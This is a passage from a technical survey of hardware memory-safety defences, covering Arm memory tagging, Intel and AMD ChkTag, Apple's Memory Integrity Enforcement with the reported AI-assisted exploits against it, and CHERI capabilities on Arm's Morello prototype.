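Meignan--Masson and colleagues recommend memory tagging as the easier choice, with an overhead of 5–10% and few changes outside the code that allocates memory. In their tests, it caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses and 88% of uses of freed memory. They judge CHERI safer but harder to adopt, with an overhead of 20–60%. It caught every out-of-bounds access, but catching uses of freed memory needs operating-system support that their Linux version lacked. MySQL couldn't run on CHERI because no suitable version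 of OpenSSL existed.

The 20–60% figure looks too pessimistic for the complete databases. Of the four that ran fully on CHERI, only LevelDB slowed by that much, and the other three slowed by 5% or less. However, four systems on a prototype are a small sample. Memory protection keys suit a different job, such as separating sensitive data from the rest or keeping a component in its own compartment. A buffer overflow inside a compartment can still overwrite anything that shares the same key.

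### What remains when switching is free

WRPKRU is already so fast that making it faster would help less than one might expect. In *Understanding the Overheads of Hardware and Language-Based IPC Mechanisms* (2021), Li, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, measured how long a secure call would take if changing the memory permissions took no time. They wrote a secure call between two components that distrust each other, with a no-op in place of the permission switch. They compared it with calls in Rust, where the language itself isolates the components, much as in Singularity.

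All of these figures are for a round trip, meaning a call and its return:

| Type of call | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Rust, ordinary call | 1–7 |
| Rust, with recovery if the called component crashes | 16–18 |
| Free hardware switch, general registers only | 111–164 |
| Free hardware switch, extended registers too | 327–406 |

Most of the remaining time goes on registers and stacks. The caller must save and restore its own registers because it can't trust the other component to preserve them. This takes 35–71 cycles for the general registers and another 216–242 for the extended ones, which hold the larger values used in fast numerical code. Finding a free stack takes 28–59 cycles, mainly because several threads may try to claim the same one. Clearing the general registers to avoid leaking secrets takes only three cycles.

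The higher figures come from long chains in which each component calls the next. Each component has its own stack on a different page, and the stacks compete for space in the cache and the TLB. Rust code stays on one stack and avoids the extra saving and restoring of registers, because the compiler guarantees that called code follows the normal rules for using them.

These totals assume a hardware switch that takes no cycles. Li and colleagues cite 20–26 cycles for changing a protection key, and a round trip needs two changes, so using keys would raise the range to roughly 150–460 cycles. That is still well below the 814 cycles they cite for a fast call between processes on Intel hardware. At a million calls a second on their 2.6 GHz machine, hardware isolation with the zero-cycle switch would use 4–16% of a core, and Rust with crash recovery would use about 0.7%.

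Li and colleagues built a chain of four network functions, including a firewall and a load balancer, and isolated each one. When the functions handled one packet per call, the C++ version with zero-overhead hardware switches ran at 54% of its unprotected speed, or 31% if it also saved the extended registers. Rust was 4–8% slower than unprotected C++. With batches of up to 32 packets, each call did more work, and the hardware-isolated versions matched Rust or beat it by up to 5%.

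A safe language has the advantage when crossings are frequent, but loses it when a program can group its work into fewer calls. Like Singularity, Rust has drawbacks with existing code and relies on a trusted compiler. The measurements don't account for Spectre, because the test machine's defences against speculative attacks were turned off.

Li and colleagues suggest that processor designers should next speed up saving and restoring registers. Software can already avoid some of that work, as Kolosick and colleagues did for WebAssembly.

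## Arm's Memory Tagging Extension

A protection key covers at least a whole page, so it can't separate one small buffer from the next. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), introduced in 2018, labels memory in 16-byte blocks. It catches many memory errors in existing C and C++ programs before an attacker can exploit them, but it does little to contain an attacker whose code is already running.

### How tags catch memory errors

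Each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag. A pointer also carries a 4-bit tag, in upper bits that the MMU ignores when it translates the address. On each read or write of tagged memory, the processor compares the two tags.

The allocator, the library code that hands out memory when a program asks for it, sets the tags. Suppose an image decoder asks for a 64-byte buffer:

1. The allocator picks a random tag, say 4, and sets it on the buffer's four blocks. It returns a pointer that also carries a 4.
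2. The decoder writes inside the buffer. The tags match, so nothing unusual happens.
3. A malicious image makes the decoder write a 65th byte. That byte belongs to the next buffer, which has tag 1. The processor reports a fault, and the kernel normally ends the program.

The same mechanism catches the use of freed memory. When the decoder frees the buffer, the allocator changes the buffer's tag, say to 9. A leftover pointer still has the tag 4, so using it causes a fault. If the allocator later gives the same memory a new random tag, the old pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching.

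Random tags therefore catch a bad access 15 times in 16. An exploit that needs two independent lucky guesses succeeds once in 256 attempts. The allocator can also ensure that neighbouring buffers never share a tag, which catches every overflow into the next buffer. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft analysis in which such overflows made up about 13% of the company's reported memory-safety flaws. Uses of freed memory made up about 26% and other out-of-bounds heap accesses about 27%, and tags are likely but not certain to catch these. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured detection rates slightly below the theoretical one.

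MTE cannot detect an overflow that stays within memory that has the same tag. A 20-byte buffer occupies two 16-byte blocks, so an overflow of up to 12 bytes goes undetected. An overflow from one field of an object into another also goes undetected, because the fields share a tag.

Detecting 94% of attacks can be enough to ruin an exploit that has to go unnoticed. If spyware must guess one tag correctly and its operator targets 1,000 phones, about 62 attacks succeed and the other 938 cause crashes. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* that such crashes would alert victims and lead the vendor to the bug, so the attacker would soon lose an exploit that can be worth millions of dollars. The argument is weaker for a server process that restarts automatically after a crash, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only 16 attempts on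 average.

### AddressSanitizer and SPARC

Developers already had a software tool for finding these errors, AddressSanitizer. The compiler inserts a check before each memory access, using a table of which bytes the program may use. The Linux kernel's version, described in Lothoré's 2026 talk *Adding KASAN support to eBPF*, has one table byte for every eight bytes of memory. This takes up 12.5% of memory, compared with 3.1% for MTE's tags (4 bits for every 128). Programs also typically take about twice as long to run with AddressSanitizer, so developers mostly use it for testing. It is more precise than tagging for small overflows, because its table can record that only part of an eight-byte group is valid.

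MTE also needs less work from developers. According to Arm, programs can use it for heap memory without being recompiled. Protecting the stack does require recompiling.

Oracle's SPARC M7 processor had hardware tags several years before Arm, but each tag covered 64 bytes. A 20-byte object therefore needed 64 bytes of memory, compared with 32 under MTE. Kaushik and colleagues write that SPARC's tagging saw little production use because it slowed programs, used extra memory and required software changes.

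### Three modes and their overhead

MTE has three modes, which differ in when the program learns of a mismatch:

- **Synchronous mode** stops the access before it takes effect and identifies the instruction responsible.
- **Asynchronous mode** lets the access go ahead and sets a flag, which the kernel checks at the next system call. Until then, an attacker can read or corrupt memory. A program usually needs a system call to send data out, so the kernel can often still stop it in time, but shared memory and side channels offer ways around this. The crash report also doesn't show which instruction was at fault.
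- **Asymmetric mode** checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously. This is an awkward compromise for security, since writes cause most memory corruption.

Noh and colleagues measured all three modes on Google's Pixel 8 phone, which has three kinds of processor core. They also measured the synchronous mode on Ampere's AmpereOne server processor, which supports only that mode. The table shows how much longer the standard SPEC CPU 2006 computing benchmarks took with heap tagging.

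| Core | Asynchronous, average | Asymmetric, average | Synchronous, average | Synchronous, worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest | 8% | 10% | 56% | 564% |
| Pixel 8, middle | 18% | 17% | 23% | 83% |
| Pixel 8, smallest | 8% | 8% | 14% | 32% |
| AmpereOne | – | – | 10% | 43% |

The 564% figure comes from a design choice in the Pixel's fastest core. A processor normally puts a write in a queue and carries on. In synchronous mode, this core makes each write wait for the previous write's tag check, which greatly slows a program that writes constantly in a short loop. The middle core doesn't do this and ran the same program only 1% slower.

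The middle core has a different problem, which also affects asynchronous mode. It seems able to track only a limited number of tag checks at once, so programs that often wait for main memory stall. The GCC compiler took 82% longer in asynchronous mode, almost as large a slowdown as in synchronous mode. Developers who choose asynchronous mode may therefore give up immediate protection for very little speed.

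AmpereOne's worst result came from tags interfering with a shortcut that passes a newly written value straight to a later read. Ampere confirmed the flaw and told Noh and colleagues that its next generation fixes it. On a newer benchmark set, SPEC CPU 2017, the average slowdown in synchronous mode was 3% on AmpereOne and 2% on Apple's M5. This suggests that tagging need not cause slowdowns as large as those on the Pixel.

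Software also caused some of the overhead. The Memcached data store ran up to 40% slower on AmpereOne even when it tagged none of its own memory. The processor was checking tags whenever the kernel accessed kernel memory, because Linux developers had assumed that turning off tag faults would also turn off the checks. A kernel patch cut the slowdown to under 5%.

### Tagging on servers

AmpereOne, launched in 2024, was the first data-centre processor with MTE. Arm's design reserves about 3% of memory for tags at startup, in case programs tag all of it. On a server with 512 GB, that would take about 15.5 GB that a cloud company could otherwise rent out. Ampere instead stores the tags in spare bits of the memory used for error correction. In one configuration this slightly weakens error correction, though the system still detects every fault.

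Kaushik and colleagues at Ampere tested a fully loaded server in two steps. They first enabled MTE in the hardware, which a cloud company would do for the whole machine, and then turned on synchronous tag checks in the program.

| Workload | Enabling the hardware | Then turning on tag checks |
|---|---|---|
| Memcached data store | 7.6% faster | No clear change |
| Redis data store | No clear change | No clear change |
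| Video conversion after upload | 1.8% slower | 5.1% slower |
| Video conversion for viewing on demand | 5.7% slower | 5.1% slower |
| nginx web server | No clear change | 2.2% faster |
| MySQL database | 3.7% slower | 3.6% slower |
| PostgreSQL database | No clear change | No clear change |

The first step also slows programs for customers who don't use tagging, because the processor has to preserve any tags already in memory and must sometimes read a stretch of memory before overwriting it. The speed-ups occur because fetching tags early also brings useful data into the cache. Ampere describes the overhead as a single-digit percentage, which is true of each step, but together the two steps slow on-demand video conversion by about 10.5%.

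Memory allocation can take longer than the tag checks. With 192 copies of SPEC CPU 2017 running at once, tagging reduced average throughput by 7.6% and GCC's by 30%. GCC reserves large areas of memory and uses only part of them, but the standard Linux allocator tagged each entire area before returning it. GCC also creates many small, short-lived objects, and each one needs its tags set and later cleared.

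Noh and colleagues tried leaving allocations of 32 KiB or more untagged. This cut the slowdown of one GCC test from 29% to 8% on the M5 and from 25% to 17% on AmpereOne. The large buffers then depend on an unmapped page after them, which stops an ordinary overflow but not an access through a stale pointer or a write that jumps past the page.

### Why tags don't confine hostile code

Tags work against an attacker who can make a program misuse a pointer but can't yet choose which instructions it runs. Code that can run any instruction can put any tag in a pointer, and can read or change the tag on a block of memory with instructions that work in user mode. As with Intel's protection keys, a compiler or checker has to keep such instructions out of the confined code.

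Cage, a system for running WebAssembly, takes this approach. The reserved region that spares 32-bit WebAssembly most explicit checks doesn't work for 64-bit addresses, which can reach far beyond it. The compiler therefore adds a bounds check before each access. Fink, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cage*, found that moving from 32-bit to 64-bit WebAssembly slowed programs by 6–8% on the Pixel 8's larger cores and 52% on its smallest. Cage replaces the bounds checks with tags:

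1. The runtime gives each sandbox its own tag and sets it on all of the sandbox's memory. The runtime's own memory keeps tag 0.
2. When the sandboxed program accesses memory, the compiled code clears the bits of the program's address that could alter the tag.
3. It then adds the result to a base pointer that carries the sandbox's tag. If the address lies outside the sandbox, the tags differ and the processor reports a fault.

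The runtime takes one tag, so a process can hold at most 15 sandboxes. Cage can also use tags to catch errors within a sandbox, but that leaves only one tag bit for the sandbox boundary, which limits the process to a single sandbox.

Cage's reported speed-ups of 4–34% over software checks, depending on the core, are unreliable. Noh and colleagues found that bugs in its published code had left most memory unchecked. In one benchmark, only 16 of 784 pages had working tags. They tested ColorGuard, a related design that saves address space by putting differently tagged sandboxes next to each other. In the worst cases, programs took 26% longer on the Pixel's middle core, 31% longer on the smallest, 3.65 times as long on the fastest and 5.6 times as long on AmpereOne.

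ColorGuard had no explicit bounds checks to remove, so it shows the overhead of tags without the speedup that Cage was meant to get from removing them. A corrected Cage might still be faster on the smallest core, where software checks are slowest. But a design that relies on tags alone also has to tag the memory of the program around the sandbox, which slows that program too.

Tags seem more useful as an addition to an existing sandbox. Firefox's sandboxed XML parser, if compromised, could change data after the browser has checked it. Copying the data out before checking it would prevent this, but Mozilla's engineers measured a 10% slowdown and considered that too much. Noh and colleagues instead changed the tag on the finished data. The parser can then no longer access the data, because the compiler used to sandbox it gives it no way to make a pointer with the matching tag. On AmpereOne,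 copying slowed the test by 9.7% and retagging slowed it by 5.1%. On the Pixel 8's fastest core, however, retagging slowed it by 41.5%. In a program with several threads, the technique would also need extra synchronization that cancels the gain.

### TikTag and StickyTags

Random tags protect memory only while the attacker doesn't know them. In 2024, two research groups reported that speculative execution can reveal them. A wrong tag causes no fault if the processor later discards the access, but it can affect what is cached. An attacker can therefore test guesses without crashing the program. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used this against Chrome and the Linux kernel on Pixel 8 phones, and found a tag in under four seconds with over 95% success. The attacker still needs a separate memory bug to exploit, but the 15-in-16 chance of detection largely disappears.

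Arm published an advisory in December 2023 and updated it in May 2024. In its reply, quoted by SecurityWeek, Arm said tags are "not expected to be a secret" from software in the same address space, so revealing one doesn't break the architecture's rules. It also said MTE's probabilistic protection was never meant to be a full solution against an attacker who can interact with the program and guess or leak tags.

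Kim and colleagues report that Google's Chrome team acknowledged the problem but chose not to fix it, because the sandbox around Chrome's JavaScript engine isn't meant to keep memory contents or tags secret. Chrome also didn't use tagging by default at the time. Google's Android team called the problem a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8, paid a reward and decided to address it in Android's own use of MTE.

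The leak matters most where attackers can already run some code and time the results, such as with JavaScript in a web page. Attackers who send a malicious image in a message have far less opportunity to do that, so tagging probably remains more effective against them.

StickyTags, from the research group VUSec, avoids the need for secrecy by using fixed, public tags, arranged so that an overflow up to a certain distance always reaches memory with a different tag. It isn't designed to detect uses of freed memory, so it rarely has to change tags, but this is a serious omission given how common those bugs are. VUSec measured an overhead of 4% for protecting both heap and stack, compared with 20.2% for a combination of existing tools that use random tags.

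### Who has tagging turned on

Google's Pixel 8 brought MTE to phones in October 2023, but only as an option that developers could turn on for testing. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixel phones, enabled it by default. In standard Android, people at higher risk of attack can turn it on through Advanced Protection, the same opt-in setting that isolates every website in Chrome. In 2025, Apple enabled an enhanced version of memory tagging by default on the iPhone 17.

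On servers, using tagging is still mostly up to individual operators. Fedora's Linux kernel has supported it since Fedora 36, but the standard allocator tags a program's heap only if someone changes a setting. Jemalloc, a popular alternative that Redis normally uses, didn't support tagging as of late 2025. In January 2026, Noh and colleagues still listed the Arm processors that cloud companies design among future implementations.

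### ChkTag

Most PCs and many servers use x86 processors, which have had no equivalent of MTE. In October 2025, Intel and AMD announced ChkTag, a shared design for x86 memory tagging. Evangelista's *ChkTag*, Intel's introduction to the design, lists ordinary programs, kernels, hypervisors and firmware among the intended uses.

ChkTag differs from MTE in two ways that could lower its overhead. Software can choose which individual instructions to check, so a compiler could leave out checks in code already known to be safe. The processor also reads tags from ordinary virtual memory, which the operating system can often supply as needed instead of reserving it at startup. AMD says that programs built for ChkTag will still run on older processors, though without its protection. This lets developers ship one version before most customers have new machines.

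AMD expected the full ChkTag specification by the end of 2025, but whether it appeared on time is unclear. The hardware still seems to be some way off. In 2026, Phoronix reported that Intel was adapting Linux's support for pointers with extra bits to prepare for ChkTag on future processors. LWN's *KASAN tag-based mode for x86* (2026) carries kernel patches from March that store tags in those extra bits but check them in software. The patches halve the memory that the kernel's existing error detector needs on x86, which makes them useful for testing.

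Pressure to finish the hardware has grown as AI systems find memory bugs faster. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (July 2026) argues that vendors can no longer rely on patches alone and presents memory tagging as one of the defences. In its demonstration, Intel blocked an AI-written exploit of the FreeBSD kernel on one of its latest laptop processors, using an existing feature that keeps a protected copy of return addresses. This stops an attacker who has already corrupted memory from redirecting the program.

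## Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

In September 2025, Apple turned memory tagging on by default in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Its system, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes on the A19 chips, and Apple later brought it to Macs with the M5. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes five years of joint work on the processor and the operating system. Apple designed MIE to counter mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments to take over the phones of a few chosen people through memory bugs. In May 2026, a small security company announced an exploit, written with help from an AI model, that worked on a Mac with MIE switched on.

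### Separating types by page

The first layer of MIE is software and uses no tags. Many exploits depend on getting two kinds of data into the same piece of memory at different times. For example, a messaging app might free an object that contains a pointer but mistakenly keep using the object. If an attacker can then place message text in the freed space, the app will treat that text as a pointer.

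Apple's allocators group objects by type and give each group its own pages, so message text is unlikely to land where an object with pointers used to be. Apple added such an allocator to the kernel in iOS 15 and to ordinary programs in iOS 17, and WebKit, its browser engine, has another. These allocators also work on older phones, and Apple reports that they are at least as fast as the ones they replaced.

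iPhone pages are 16 KB, so this method can't separate two small objects in the same group. An overflow from one object into the next stays within pages that the program may use. So does an access through a leftover pointer after another object from the same group has taken the old one's place.

### Enhanced tagging for small objects

Tags protect small objects that share a page, which page permissions can't separate. The allocator always gives neighbouring small objects different tags. Allocations that fill several pages don't need tags, because page permissions can protect them.

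Apple considered Arm's first version of tagging too weak to use as a defence, and worked with Arm on a revision, Enhanced MTE, which Arm released in 2022. One of the two changes that mattered most to Apple was dropping asynchronous checks, which left only the synchronous mode, according to Apple's *Operating system integrity*.

The other change concerns untagged memory, such as the global variables where a program often keeps its settings. The original design doesn't check accesses to this memory, so an attacker with an overflow in a tagged buffer could jump past the tagged neighbours and change the settings directly. Under Enhanced MTE, the attacker can't reach untagged memory from a tagged region without knowing that region's tag.

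### Keeping the tags secret

Both changes are of little use if attackers can find out the tags, as TikTag did on Google's Pixel phones through speculative execution. Apple had made a similar mistake itself. Its pointer authentication, introduced in 2018, adds a cryptographic signature to pointers that control which code runs next, and timing differences in the first version could reveal a valid signature. For MIE, Apple lists three ways to learn a tag and a defence against each:

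1. **Timing the tag check.** Apple designed the processor so that tag values have no influence on speculative execution.
2. **Predicting the next tag.** The system frequently restarts its random number generator from a new value.
3. **Reading tags through Spectre.** The usual compiler defences slow programs too much. Apple instead limits how far a speculative read can reach, at almost no cost in processor time. It estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code in the target to have a better than 95% chance of success.

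The third defence has an exception, since an attacker may need only one suitable piece of code if it is related to the bug they are exploiting.

The Secure Page Table Monitor, a small component with more privileges than the kernel, guards the memory that holds the tags, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory still can't simply change them. The kernel also follows a program's tag rules when it accesses memory on the program's behalf. Connor and colleagues had defeated protection keys on Linux partly because the kernel ignored the keys during such accesses.

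### How Apple kept the overhead down

Tag checks take time, so Apple designed the system to need as few as possible. Its engineers worked out which objects the allocators couldn't protect, estimated how many tag checks the operating system would make for those objects, and built the chip to handle that load. After finishing the hardware design, they found further software changes that reduced the overhead of the checks. A company that buys its processors or its operating system from someone else would find this much harder.

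Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal. It also says it gave up an "extraordinary" amount of chip area, processor speed and memory, but it doesn't say how much and publishes no benchmark. 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* lists "zero overhead" and about 3% extra memory, without measurements. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Apple's own statement that tag checks add overhead. The 3% matches the share of memory that Arm's design reserves for tags, or about 256 MB on a phone with 8 GB.

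The 2% average slowdown that Noh and colleagues measured on the M5 is better evidence. Their GCC test slowed far more, but recovered most of its speed once they left large allocations untagged, a division of work much like Apple's. They tested only tagging on a Mac chip, not all of MIE on a phone. Their results still make Apple's claim believable for most programs, but suggest that a program that constantly allocates memory could slow down noticeably more.

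MIE is off by default for other companies' apps, including the messaging and social apps that Apple regards as likely entry points for attackers. Developers have to enable it in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which can take some work. The tag occupies the upper bits of a pointer, so Apple advises developers to check any code that hashes, compares or does arithmetic on pointer values.

### Apple's test against real exploits

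From 2020 to 2025, one of Apple's own teams attacked MIE, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype chips. The team took exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones and tried to make them work despite MIE. In an exploit chain, each exploit gives the attacker the access needed for the next one.

Apple shows results for six of these exploit chains. The allocators, the tags or both stopped every one, usually at an early step. Before MIE, an attacker who lost the use of one memory bug could usually substitute another. Apple's team tried such substitutions and couldn't repair any of the chains. Because old exploits are a poor guide to how attackers will adapt, the team also examined newer bugs that it thought most likely to survive MIE. The few that still had some effect were too unreliable to build an exploit on.

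This is a demanding test, but Apple chose the bugs, judged the results, and had to guess which new bugs would suit an attacker best. Apple names one exception, an overflow that stays inside a single allocation. It calls such bugs extremely rare and says even fewer would lead to a complete exploit. The first public exploit against MIE used two other kinds of bug.

### Calif's macOS exploit

Calif is a small security company that looks for flaws in widely used software. TechRadar reports that it was among a handful of companies that received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Calif found the macOS bugs on April 25 and had a working exploit on May 1. It reported them to Apple in person and announced the result on May 14, according to Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026). The exploit let an ordinary user of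 an M5 Mac take full control of the machine with MIE active in the kernel. It required an existing account on the Mac, so an outside attacker would first need another way in.

Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because, according to Calif, they belonged to known classes. The model also helped throughout exploit development. But Calif found that the model had difficulty bypassing MIE on its own because the defence was so new, and that the work of Calif's specialists was decisive at that step.

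Calif described the bugs after Apple fixed them in macOS 26.6. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) places both in the code that connects a Mac to network file servers. One bug exposed old kernel data to the user from an uncleared buffer. The other was a type confusion, in which the kernel interprets one kind of object as another.

Neither bug starts with the sort of access that tags are good at catching. In the first, the kernel reads a buffer that it has properly allocated. In the second, it follows a valid pointer to a live object and misinterprets what it finds there. Keeping types on separate pages doesn't help either, because the object never moved. How tags and allocators deal with the common kinds of memory error follows from the way they work:

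| Error | Does MIE stop it? |
|---|---|
| Overflow into a neighbouring small object | Yes, the tags differ |
| Freed memory reused for a different group of types | Mostly, since groups have separate pages |
| Freed memory reused within the same group | Usually, since the tag changes |
| Overflow between fields of one object | No, the fields share a tag |
| Reading a valid buffer that still holds old data | No, the pointer and tag match |
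| Treating a live object as the wrong type | Not at the first step, but later steps may fail |

Later steps matter because a bug of the last kind usually leads to an invalid access eventually, which MIE may catch. Calif's exploit got through these steps as well. Calif calls it a data-only attack, meaning it changes data the kernel relies on without redirecting the kernel to other code. This avoids pointer authentication's checks on return addresses and function pointers. It doesn't avoid every defence, since ironPeak notes that the kernel keeps its most sensitive data on pages that only one audited function can change.

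Calif planned to present the full exploit at the Black Hat conference in August and publish a technical report afterwards. By mid-November the report was still not on Calif's list of Apple research, so it is hard to tell from its published work which of MIE's layers failed and which didn't apply.

### The iPhone jailbreaks

The macOS result left open whether iPhones would resist attack better, since Apple had designed MIE mainly for them. On October 16, 2026, at the Hexacon conference in Paris, Calif took over an iPhone 18 Pro. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) lists demonstrations through Signal and iMessage. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that in both, the victim only had to open a PDF.

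The result was a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on what software can do. It survived a restart without help from a computer, which nobody had shown on current iPhones since iOS 9. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) explains that such an exploit chain must escape the app's sandbox, take over the kernel and defeat hardware defences such as pointer authentication. *L’iPhone Duo déjà jailbreaké sous iOS 27.1 !* (Martin, 2026) reports that a week later Calif jailbroke the folding iPhone Duo within hours of its launch.

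Apple responded in late October with its iOS and macOS 27.2 updates, which fixed 286 flaws, according to *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs* (Kovacs, 2026). Calif said that iOS 27.2 fixed most of the flaws its jailbreak had used.

On November 3, Calif showed that its attack also worked in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off risky features for people who expect to be targets. Calif infected an iPhone 18 Pro running an older version of iOS, and the jailbreak was still there after Calif updated the phone to iOS 27.2. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that Apple had not fixed the flaw by November 12 because Calif hadn't sent it the details. It was unclear whether the attack could infect a phone already running iOS 27.2. The victim had to accept a file over AirDrop, which by default only takes files from contacts.

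Stefan Esser, a researcher on Calif's team, said that the iPhone's Preview app runs with MIE only when Lockdown Mode is on. In that mode, iPhones use Preview to open PDFs from Safari or AirDrop. Apple's default therefore leaves out at least one program that reads untrusted files. Turning MIE on for Preview would not have been enough by itself, though, since the November attack succeeded with MIE active.

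### Did MIE do its job?

Apple's stated aim was to make spyware much more expensive to develop and maintain, and one successful exploit doesn't mean MIE failed by that standard. MIE stopped every exploit chain in Apple's test. Calif agrees that MIE was never meant to be unbreakable, and its exploit required experienced kernel researchers as well as one of the best AI models available. Calif has shown only demonstrations and says it won't release a jailbreak tool.

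AI may be reducing the work an attack takes faster than new chips can increase it. Calif got past MIE in about five days, after Apple had spent five years building it. In August, Calif reported two exploits, produced in four hours, that took over Macs remotely. Rechsteiner writes that the team reportedly has access to an unreleased OpenAI model for security work, and that it can now build attacks needing one click or none within a few hours. These are Calif's own figures, and it is unclear from the August report whether the exploits had to bypass MIE.

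Five years against five days is a poor comparison, however. Apple's work applies to every memory bug on every new device, while Calif's exploit relied on two bugs that an update removed. The number of bugs an attacker can use depends on two things:

usable bugs per year = bugs found per year × share that survive MIE

Suppose an attacker finds 100 suitable memory bugs a year and 2% of them, or two, remain exploitable under MIE. If AI raises the number found to 1,000, the attacker has 20 exploitable bugs, even though MIE is as effective as before. Apple would have to cut the exploitable share to 0.2% to bring the number back to two. It can improve the software layers through updates, and Blazakis and colleagues note that it keeps doing so, but new hardware checks reach only people who buy new devices.

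The same reasoning applies to defenders, because a bug that Apple fixes first is no use to an attacker. Calif alone reported 38 flaws to Apple between March and late July. If AI helps Apple remove bugs as fast as it helps attackers find them, MIE could keep most of its value. But attackers with the same tools may also find a flaw before the fix reaches everyone's phone.

Current iPhone exploit chains also include ways around many of the protections Apple has added since 2018, according to iVerify. Once someone has paid to develop these exploits, other groups can reuse them, which makes the high development cost less of a deterrent. MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026) describes how Coruna, a kit for iOS 13 to 17.2.1, passed from a surveillance company's customer to Russian spies and then to Chinese criminals.

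MIE has probably made attacks on new iPhones more expensive, but the events of 2026 make it doubtful that this advantage will last as long as the phones do. Real attacks would be better evidence than demonstrations. In September 2026, Apple patched an out-of-bounds write in its graphics code that attackers had probably used against a small number of people, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026). MIE should often stop this type of bug, but it isn't known whether any of the victims had a phone with MIE.

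## CHERI capabilities measured on Arm's Morello processor

Memory tagging checks a small number that accompanies an ordinary pointer. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces the pointer with a capability, an unforgeable reference that carries an address and the rights to use it. Capabilities always catch out-of-bounds accesses and allow compartments inside one process, but they double the size of every pointer. Arm built a prototype processor, Morello, to test CHERI at full speed. Some programs ran as fast as before, and one took 2.7 times as long.

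### What a capability contains

A capability on Morello takes up 128 bits of memory, plus one bit that the processor keeps elsewhere.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Address | The same 64-bit address as an ordinary pointer |
| Bounds | The start and end of the memory that the capability can reach, in compressed form |
| Permissions | Whether it allows reading, writing or executing, and whether it allows loading and storing other capabilities |
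| Object type | A number that matches a compartment's code with its data |
| Validity tag | One bit, outside normal memory, that marks the capability as genuine |

*Fast Protection-Domain Crossing in the CHERI Capability-System Architecture* (Watson, Norton and colleagues) describes an older format that took 256 bits because it stored the start, the length and the current position as full 64-bit numbers. Capabilities can be compressed because the bounds usually lie close to the address and share its upper bits, so a capability needs to store only the lower bits of each bound and a scale. Small objects get exact bounds, but the bounds of very large ones must fall on round addresses.

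*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) shows some capabilities printed from a running program. One holds the address 0xfffff5e18314 and allows reads and writes from 0xfffff5e1830c up to 0xfffff5e18331, so it covers 37 bytes and points to the ninth.

Three rules prevent a program from forging a capability:

1. The processor refuses any access through a capability whose validity tag is off.
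2. An ordinary write over any part of a stored capability turns its tag off.
3. Instructions that make a new capability from an old one can keep or reduce its rights, but never add to them.

When the machine starts, the firmware holds capabilities for all of memory. It passes narrower ones to the kernel, which passes even narrower ones to each program.

Suppose a program stores a customer record at addresses 4,000 to 4,047, with a 32-byte name followed by a 16-byte password. To have a library print the name, the program passes it a capability narrowed to addresses 4,000 to 4,031. If the library reads address 4,032, the processor reports a fault. If it tries to widen the bounds, the result isn't a valid capability. If it stores the capability in memory, edits the bounds as plain data and loads the result, the tag is off. The library can't reach the password by any of these routes, even if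 an attacker controls every instruction it runs.

CHERI has no secret to guess, unlike memory tagging, and no instruction that adds rights, unlike Intel's protection keys, so nobody needs to scan untrusted code for one. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) cites a machine-checked proof that Morello's instruction set preserves key security properties for any sequence of instructions.

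Narrow bounds can break working C code. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier, 2023) gives the example of a function that takes a pointer to one array element and adds one to reach the next. If the pointer's bounds cover only the first element, the next is out of bounds, and the programmer has to use the array's own capability instead.

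### Compartments in one address space

Running code can use the capabilities in its registers and any others it can reach by loading through them. If none of these give it access to the rest of the program, the code is in a compartment. All compartments can share one page table, so switching between them doesn't require changing page tables or refilling the TLB.

Code that uses ordinary pointers can also run in a compartment. The processor checks the code's data accesses against one default capability and its instructions against another, which confines the program to one range of data and one range of code.

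A compartment also needs a way to call another without being able to jump into the middle of it. CHERI provides this with sealed capabilities. A program can store a sealed capability or pass it on, but can't change it or access memory through it. In the 2016 design, a call works like this:

1. The caller holds two sealed capabilities for the other compartment, one for its code and one for its data. It clears any argument registers it isn't using.
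2. The caller runs an instruction named CCall. The processor checks that both capabilities are genuine and sealed, and that their object types match. Without the last check, a caller could combine one compartment's code with another's data.
3. A short routine in the kernel saves the caller's return point on a stack that neither compartment can reach. It rejects arguments that point into the caller's own stack, because the program will soon reuse that memory. It then unseals the pair, clears the remaining registers and starts the called code.
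4. On return, the kernel clears the registers again and restores the caller.

Sharing data only requires passing a pointer. A browser could give its image decoder a read-only capability for the compressed file and a writable one for the pixels, with no copying. The browser would still have to check the values the decoder returns.

In *CHERI* (2015), Watson, Woodruff and colleagues tried compartments on tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic and parses packets from untrusted sources. Its existing sandbox protected the rest of the machine, but an attacker who took over tcpdump could still hide later packets from the user. With CHERI, a separate compartment could handle each layer of a packet, and the program could restart a failed compartment and continue. The researchers judged that their compartments would contain 27 of 29 known flaws. The changes added just over 1% to the code.

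### Comparison with process-based sandboxes

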